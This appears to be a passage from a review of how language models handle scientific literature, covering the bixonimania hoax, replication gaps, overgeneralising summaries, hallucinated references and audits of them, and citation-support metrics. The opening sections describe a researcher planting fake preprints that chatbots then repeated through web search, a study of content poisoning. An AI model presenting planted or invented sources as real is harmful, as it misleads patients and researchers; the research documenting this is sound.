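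The fake studies contained many clues. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists a university that does not exist, thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a statement that the whole paper was made up. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". But the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the preprints, reads like that of an ordinary trial, with 50 participants and four weeks of daily exposure. Its one oddity is a wavelength of 500–700 nanometres for blue light, which is the range from green to red. A system that indexed only abstracts would have missed the other clues.

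*Smithsonian* magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*, reports that Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and that Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told *Scientific American* that when users described only symptoms, chatbots suggested allergies and other common explanations before bixonimania.

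Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how text from the web enters training data, but the chatbots probably found the material behind their first replies through live web search. Those replies came within a few weeks or months, which is very little time for new pages to enter a model's weights, and the preprint server did not post *Bixonimania* until 6 May. If the chatbots did use live search, the case is mainly a failure of retrieval. Because the word was new, every page that mentioned it came from the hoax, and a search could find nothing to contradict it. For a false claim about a well-studied disease, a search would find more pages from other sources. The published accounts give examples of replies but not how often chatbots accepted or rejected the disease, so they do not provide a failure rate.

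A peer-reviewed article then cited the hoax. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Their discussion section cites the hoax and describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal, *Cureus*, later retracted the paper. Until then, a chatbot could have made a claim about a nonexistent disease and cited a real, peer-reviewed article that fully supported it. The preprint server withdrew the original hoax, posted under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it.

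### Failed replications and outdated guidance

A paper that other researchers cannot replicate usually gets no mark at all. The journal has no reason to retract an honest study that happened to get a misleading result, and the failed replication appears as a separate paper, if anyone publishes it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the resulting distortion with a "null result gap":

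Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate)

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful. In a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated, which leaves a gap of 0.56 between the two rates. On these figures, a model that faithfully repeated every paper's conclusion would present 92 of 100 hypotheses as successful when only about 36 would replicate, so its confidence would match the literature but be far too high. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan chose these fields for their well-known replication problems, so the figures do not describe science as a whole. A failed replication can also result from chance or a difference in methods.

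Retrieval may widen the gap, since a question framed around a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it. Researchers who get negative results are less likely to mention them in the title or abstract, where search programs look. Many never write them up, so there is no document to retrieve. In one set of social science experiments that Chauhan cites, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones.

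Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many experiments supported it, but a large 2016 replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An assistant that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a new research programme based on the theory and cite every source accurately. Chauhan also multiplies assumed biases in retrieval, writing and automated review (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to conclude that a research agent could amplify the distortion about 2.18 times. Nobody has measured those factors in a working system, so the number only illustrates how modest biases can compound.

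Clinical guidelines also go out of date. The old edition keeps its citations after a new one appears, and a search of a collection that holds both can return either. In *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) say that general safeguards may not handle outdated information and conflicting results, but they do not measure how often models mishandle these problems. Sorting by date helps with successive editions of one guideline but works less well for individual studies, because a small new trial does not outweigh a large older one.

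### Summaries that drop the limits

A model can also turn a sound study into an unreliable claim by leaving out who took part, how long the study lasted or how large the effect was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

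- The summary makes a general statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", where the original describes particular participants or quantities.
- It changes a result from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample becomes a standing fact.
- It turns a description of a result into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added a general judgement about safety.

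The researchers tested three prompts: a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many summaries contained one, for the four recent models tested with all three prompts.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
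|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. They also suspect that training on human feedback rewards confident, widely applicable answers. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

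Models also did worse than expert writers. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The models might have compared better with press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate.

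These figures are not rates of harmful error, because changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation even when other evidence justifies the broader claim. The study used the original text as its standard and did not check whether that text's conclusions were sound. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and they differed so much from one another that today's models may not behave the same way.

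Common automatic scores can miss this kind of error. Jaaouine and King scored summaries of yeast abstracts by how closely their words and meaning matched the abstract. Repeating one or two of the abstract's sentences in the prompt, even randomly chosen ones, increased the overlap in wording. But a summary can share most of its words with an abstract and still omit "over 26 weeks", and a summary of a retracted abstract can score as well as any other.

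### Checking and weighing the evidence

Retractions are the easiest of these problems to check automatically. Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, distributes the Retraction Watch database, which lists retracted and questioned papers. A program can look up each paper before the model uses it and check the references again in the finished answer. Labenbacher and colleagues favour the second check because developers cannot remove a retracted paper from a trained model's weights. Until tools run these checks reliably, MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* advises readers to look up critical articles themselves in the database or in PubMed.

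The database can list only the problems that someone has noticed. Cureus had published 108,394 articles by the end of April 2026 and retracted 227 of them (0.2%), but the other 99.8% are not necessarily sound. Retraction is also not always final. Of the 219 papers that Thelwall and colleagues initially collected, journals had retracted and then replaced or republished 26, and had reinstated one. A useful record would include the reason for the retraction and a link to any corrected version.

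Developers also have to decide what to do with a retracted paper once they find it. Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found that some tools flagged a famous retracted paper, others summarised it without a warning, and Scopus AI left it out without comment. A visible warning is usually more helpful than leaving the paper out. Leaving it out prevents the error in that answer, but a reader who already believes the finding doesn't learn about the retraction, and later papers that relied on it stay in the results.

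Filters by study type serve a different purpose, which is to select studies with strong designs. In medicine, a randomised trial generally gives better evidence about a treatment than an observational study, and a review of many trials gives better evidence still. Experts who grade evidence then adjust for small samples, inconsistent results and signs of bias, but a filter uses only the study's label. The bixonimania preprint was presented as a randomised controlled trial, so a filter for trials would have included it and might have ranked it above honest observational research.

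Early results from having models read and grade whole papers are discouraging. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors of method, and the answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and journal. Rates near 100% don't help a reader choose between papers. A spot check also found that some of the supposed errors were trivial and others were not errors.

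Filtering sources by journal prestige or citation count, as Galactica's team did when it excluded little-cited journals, removes correct findings that most of a field has not yet accepted. A new failed replication starts with no citations, while the study it contradicts may have thousands, so the filter drops the correction and keeps the error. It also admits many papers it should exclude; the ten most cited retracted papers include work from *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Citation counts can reasonably help a system rank results if it also searches specifically for failed replications and contrary results and shows them next to the findings they dispute.

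## References to works that do not exist

Besides inventing works and getting the details of real ones wrong, models sometimes cite web addresses that don't work, either because the page no longer exists or because the model made up the address. Researchers have tested models for each of these faults, and several teams have searched published papers for citations to invented works.

### Invented works

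About half of the references ChatGPT gave in early tests were made up. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, put the share at 51% across six earlier studies with 732 references. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4.

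Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. The model gave 176 references and invented 35 of them (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have less published research. Galactica's invented titles showed a similar pattern. Of the invented references, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who checks only that the link works would miss these.

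The wording of a request may also affect whether references are valid. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, plausibly because a model that must supply a reference cannot abstain. With so few documents, the finding is only suggestive.

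Newer models invent far fewer works. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that the models rarely cited works that did not exist. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings, including the one on invented references, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class a finding as expired if the trend across models leaves a fifth or less of the original effect, and the finding on invented references has expired by that measure. Some models still invent references, however.

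### Corrupted details

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a reference outright, but the references it gave had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured citation errors in BibTeX, a format that stores a reference's author, title, year and other details in separate fields. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on. For each of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, they gave the model the title and first author and asked for the BibTeX entry. They compared nine fields of each entry with bibliographic records and counted a field as correct if it matched any published version of the paper.

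The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no error at all. Accuracy depended mostly on how well known and how old the paper was:

| Papers | Fields correct | Page numbers correct | Entries with no error, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23–39% |

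The 50.9% figure sounds worse than it is, because a missing issue number was enough to fail an entry. The model left out 10.1% of all fields, invented 1.8%, and filled 1.0% with details from another work. But the test of authors was lenient, since it required only the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

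They conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The table is consistent with that, but famous papers also appear on many more web pages, so they are easier to find. Search quality also matters, since Gemini got 83.4% of fields right for recent papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 57% and 55%.

A program can avoid these errors by copying the details instead of generating them. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote one that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the stored record. When the models revised their entries against these records, the share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and few correct details became wrong. The method worked less well when the model searched and revised in a single step. Queen and Zou's later test was about invented works, so it does not show whether newer models also get page numbers right.

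### Dead and invented web addresses

A cited page that does not load may have existed once, or it may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. They called an address that failed to load stale if the archive held a copy, and hallucinated if it did not. They checked the addresses that ten models cited in their answers to 100 research questions. Two of the models were research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The table gives the rates for five of the models as shares of all the addresses each model cited.

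| Model | Addresses | Failed to load | No archived copy | Archived but gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across the ten models, 5% to 18% of URLs failed and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. The two research agents together had a higher rate of unarchived URLs than the other models (10.7% against 4.8%), but Google's agent accounts for the difference. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models.

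Rao and colleagues describe the rates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds. That is doubtful because the archive is incomplete, so a real page that has since gone offline counts as invented if the archive never saved it. A model can also give an invented address for a real article. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models invented works.

A second experiment tested newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from experts in 32 fields. Across 168,021 web addresses, the failure rate was 8.5% for GPT-5.1, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for Gemini. The team then gave the models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their answers on a fifth of the questions. The failure rate on these questions dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. The tool could not classify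 another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of those sampled were live. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

### An audit of 111 million references

Tests like these measure what models produce, but authors may catch the errors before they publish. To find out how many errors remain, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). For PubMed Central, the team used a random tenth of recent papers.

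The audit looked for titles that match no known work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out the steps, which start after the removal of references that have no title:

1. A program searches two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the 20 most similar titles. It accepts a title that differs by at most three single-character edits, one that forms the beginning or end of the other, or one that differs by no more than about a tenth of the combined length. This step matched 95.1% of references.
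2. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, removes references to news articles, reports and other non-academic documents. It also extracts the title again where the software had picked out the wrong words. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained.
3. A program looks for the remaining works on Google Scholar. It accepts a work that has its own record there, or one that at least three other records cite or mention.

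The references left after the third step are "unmatched", and many of them are real works that the databases lack or titles that the software misread. Such failures also occurred before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at a fairly steady rate. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as a baseline and attribute only the increase above it to language models:

estimated hallucinated references in a month = references in that month × (unmatched rate that month − baseline rate)

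Suppose that the papers in a repository contained 500,000 references in November 2022, and that 2,000 of them, or 0.40%, had no match. In August 2025 the papers contain 800,000 references, and 5,600 of them, or 0.70%, have no match. The excess is 0.30 percentage points, which gives

800,000 × (0.0070 − 0.0040) = 2,400

The other 3,200 count as ordinary errors. The method does not identify which of the 5,600 references belong to which group, so it can estimate a rate for the repository but cannot be used to judge any single reference or author. In the actual analysis, the team used a regression that compares references to the same journal or conference over time, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not look like a rise in invented works.

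| Repository | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN's rate stands out, but it comes from the fewest references, only about 40,000 that month if the estimated 767 hallucinated references are 1.91% of the total. The figure for PubMed Central must have been scaled up to the whole collection, because the sample averaged fewer than 300,000 references a month. For 2025 as a whole, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four repositories.

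Most of these references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A typical affected paper therefore has one or two invented references in a mostly sound list, where they are harder to notice than in a list full of them.

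Among arXiv papers, last authors of papers with invented references had published 62% less before 2023 than last authors of comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. Small teams cited invented works at higher rates than large teams. Invented references were less likely than real ones to name an identifiable author, but the identifiable authors they named had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Galactica's developers had worried about this kind of bias in 2022.

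### Rates per reference and rates per paper

Other audits count affected papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. Software compared references to arXiv and to conferences in the field with several databases, and flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers that had no close match. The team then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper. They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected.

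In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had searched nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central for invented references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team found 4,046 invented references among the 97.1 million it checked.

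Bienz and colleagues compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences before and after chatbots arrived. They found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, where 13 of 353 papers contained them. Some of the 38 cited real works under reworded titles. *GhostCite* covered 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, and Tay reports that 1.07% of them had invalid or fabricated references.

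| Audit | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | Share of references, above the baseline | 0.27% in August 2025 |
| *Lancet* letter, PubMed Central | Share of papers with at least one invented reference | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues, language technology | Share of papers with at least one invented reference | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
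| Bienz and colleagues, high-performance computing | Share of papers with at least one untraceable reference | 0% in 2021, 3.7% in 2025 |
| *GhostCite*, AI and security | Share of papers with at least one invalid reference | 1.07% for 2020–2025 |

The two PubMed Central figures look alike, but they measure different things. If a paper has n references and each has an independent probability r of being invented, then

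share of papers with at least one = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each. With r = 0.27%, the formula gives 12.9% of papers affected. But invented references tend to cluster, because an author who accepts one unchecked reference probably accepts others. If every affected paper had five invented references, the same rate would affect only 2.8% of papers. Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires both the length of the reference lists and the degree of clustering.

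In an interview with Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said that review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Longer reference lists alone could produce such a difference. If every reference were equally likely to be invented, a review with 80 references would have, on average, 60% more invented references than an article with 50.

Tay gives the *Lancet* letter's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were invented. This is about a twentieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues found in their larger audit for the same collection a few months earlier.

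Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed assigns to each article it lists. This left out 23% of the references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented work has no identifier, so it could be counted only if its reference included a wrong one. The letter's rates are therefore best read as a minimum. The trend is more informative than the level, and both audits of PubMed Central show a steep rise that began in 2024.

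### How much of the rise language models explain

The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect, because none of these audits observed an author using a chatbot. Part of the evidence is timing. Untraceable references were rare and steady until late 2022 and have increased in every repository since. Zhao and colleagues scored arXiv abstracts for signs of AI writing and found that fields with more such signs had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers.

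The steepest rise came only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz told Lin that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, which pushes their appearance into 2024. This delay can't fully explain the timing, because the rise in arXiv preprints, which are posted without peer review, came at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new AI search and research assistants caused the rise by making it easy to generate whole reference lists.

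Paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers, are another possible cause. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues list them alongside deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI, but their analysis could not determine the cause. Topaz described one journal in which two names recurred on 11 papers in one year, with 15 invented references across unrelated fields. Mills can also use language models, so this explanation partly overlaps with the main one. Invented references are spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that mills are not the main source.

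Gaps in the databases are a more serious problem for automatic matching. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but manual checks found an invented reference in only one in ten. The baseline corrects for such false alarms as long as they stay equally common, but it would fail if authors began to cite more works that the databases lack, such as those in languages other than English. To limit this problem, Zhao and colleagues dropped references to journals that had appeared fewer than ten times in their PubMed Central data before 2023. This also removes invented works in invented journals, which lowers the estimate.

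The *Lancet* team used a language model to separate invented references from abbreviated titles and had people check a sample of the results. Topaz put the accuracy at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be false alarms. If these occurred at a steady rate, they would make up more than a third of the small count for 2023 but very little of the count for 2026, and the true rise would be steeper than the reported one.

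People also misquoted titles before chatbots existed, and others copied the mistakes. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a nonexistent work can look real to someone who searches for it. An author can therefore cite a chatbot's invention without having used a chatbot. These Google Scholar entries have multiplied since 2024, and they also weaken the audit's third step, which accepts an invented work once it has enough mentions.

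The annual total of 146,932 depends on a projection, because the data end in August 2025 and Zhao and colleagues extended an exponential curve to December. August's estimates add up to 12,738, so even with no further growth, the last four months would contribute about 51,000, more than a third of the total. In the *Lancet* figures, the rate was still rising in early 2026, which supports the direction of the projection but not its exact size.

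Language models are the best explanation for most of the increase, though the annual total is much less certain than the trend. Queen and Zou's finding that newer models rarely invent references is consistent with this explanation, because authors may use older or cheaper models, and the two largest audits stop in August 2025 and February 2026, before most of the current models appeared. An audit of papers from late 2026 would show whether better models have reversed the rise.

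### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for quality, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these papers were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Rejecting poor papers therefore removes some invented references, but an estimated 78.8% still passed moderation.

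To see whether peer review removes hallucinated references, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained, which shows that reviewers and editors seldom remove them from papers they publish. The sample contains only preprints that a journal accepted, so it does not show how many hallucinated references journals kept out by rejecting papers. Journals with the highest impact had lower rates and those with the lowest had higher rates, with no clear trend in between.

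Fabricated references are hard to catch, even for a careful author. Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference because he knew that such tools hallucinate, but a journal editor still found one that did not exist.

In September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain, which it retracted on 6 July 2026. Li and Mei (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to turn into formatted references, then submitted the result without checking it. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules. The PubMed identifiers lead to real articles, so an ordinary lookup program would have returned the correct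 details.

When the *Lancet* letter appeared, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers it identified. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a pharmacy paper from November 2025 that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of the site's founders. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of its *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, who could not explain how several fake references had got into it.

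Rules that require authors to disclose their use of AI have had little visible effect. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied had such a rule, but no paper disclosed using AI to generate references. One acknowledged using AI only for grammar, but a ChatGPT tracking tag at the end of a web address revealed the undisclosed use.

Some publishers now check references with software. Li and Mei, citing the news site STAT, report that the *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no invented references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also said they had tools to verify references, while PLOS was still looking for one. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run such checks before peer review.

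The choice of tool matters because invented references are rare. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of genuine references as fake, while CiteAudit, a system that searches databases and the web, was right 97.2% of the time. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 references, of which 30 are invented, and CiteAudit is equally accurate on both kinds. It would catch about 29 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 280 real ones. An editor can look through about 300 references but could not reasonably reject a paper because of a single flag. Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence. In Sakai and colleagues' study, 77% of the papers with at least four flagged references contained an invented one, compared with 5% of those with one flag.

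Editors and researchers disagree about the penalty for inventing references. In a commentary that accompanied the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued that it is misconduct and that journals should retract any paper that contains an invented reference. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, since an author may have copied the error from Google Scholar or a reference manager. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) takes a middle position and focuses on papers in which the citations serve as data. In a systematic review, for instance, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing a study means inventing a result. In most other papers, one invented reference shows that the authors did not check their list, and an editor would need to see how much of the argument depends on that reference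 before choosing between a correction and a retraction.

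## Whether a cited paper supports the claim

A database lookup can confirm that a paper exists, but checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the paper. Expert review is slow and expensive, so most large studies use another language model, known as a model judge. Their scores depend on how the researchers define support and how often the judge is wrong.

### A definition of support

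Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test is part of a standard they call "attributable to identified sources". The full standard requires the system to supply P along with the statement s. P is a set of parts of some collection, such as a paragraph from a paper. The reader also interprets the statement at a particular time.

The time at which a claim is made matters. An article from 2021 can support the sentence "the largest trial of dorvapine so far enrolled 400 people" in 2021 but not in 2026, because someone may have run a larger trial since. The standard also refers to parts of a collection, so a link to a forty-page article identifies the evidence only loosely.

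The test also depends on the reader's background knowledge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the statement gives the total for the trilogy. To accept it, the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films. A kidney specialist has much more background knowledge than an ordinary reader, so the two may disagree about whether a technical passage on kidney disease supports a claim.

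### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this standard into two scores for a benchmark called ALCE. Suppose an answer has n statements, and the statement sᵢ cites the set of passages Cᵢ. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the text p entails the statement s, and 0 otherwise. Then

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ contains at least one passage and φ(all of Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise

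citation recall = (1/n) × Σ recall(sᵢ)

For precision, ALCE defines a citation c as irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the answer.

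The following answer is invented:

> Dorvapine lowers systolic blood pressure by about 8 mmHg in adults with chronic kidney disease (A, B). It also slows the loss of kidney function (C). Regulators in Canada and Japan have approved it (D, E).

A is a trial that reports the fall in blood pressure, and B is a survey of how common kidney disease is. C is a trial that did not measure kidney function. D and E are the Canadian and Japanese approval notices.

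| Citation | Supports its sentence alone | Other citations suffice without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 1 |
| B | No | Yes | 0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | No | 1 |
| E | No | No | 1 |

The first and last sentences have full support and the middle one has none, so citation recall is 2/3. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 3/5. C scores 0 only because its sentence has a recall of 0. Without the recall requirement, C would score 1, since no other citation supports the sentence.

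ALCE does not penalise a second citation that could support the sentence on its own, because human authors often cite several sources for an important claim. A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a retrieved passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also score fluency and correctness.

Other benchmarks use the same two names for different calculations. *MAVIS* (2025), which tests answers to questions about images, gives partial support a score of 0.5 and averages the citations within each sentence before averaging the sentences. If D and E each get 0.5, the three sentences have precisions of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The same answer then has a precision of 33% instead of 60%.

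### From an answer to a verdict

Automatic checkers usually begin by splitting an answer into claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a program called SourceCheckup that uses GPT-4 for this. One sentence in their study said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic mutation develop disease from iron overload. GPT-4 split it into two claims, one for each sex. A doctor who reviewed 330 such claims found all of them in the original answers, along with six others that GPT-4 had missed.

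Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change the score. If a checker divides the sentence about Canada and Japan into two claims, each needs only one approval notice, and recall for the dorvapine answer rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

The checker then has to find the relevant passage. ALCE makes this easy by having systems cite 100-word passages, but the evidence in a research article may be a single line. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models to name a document and quote the supporting words. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's citations that are right with the share of the right sources it found. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for documents but only 6 for quotations, while Gemma 3 12B scored 37 for documents and 29 for quotations.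 Larger models may well do better, and a quotation can support a claim without matching the one that annotators chose. Even so, citing the correct document is weak evidence that a model has identified the right passage.

Finally, the checker tests whether the passage entails the claim. ALCE uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of texts labelled for entailment. Most newer benchmarks give a general-purpose model the claim, the passage and written instructions.

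### Hard cases in scientific writing

Suppose a patient asks an assistant what dorvapine does, and it answers "Dorvapine lowers blood pressure," citing a study in mice. The study doesn't support that answer because, as a reply to a patient, it means that the drug works in people. The sentence looks like a fair report of the study only when read alone. Under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, the answer is correctly classed as unsupported, because the standard applies to what a sentence means in its context.

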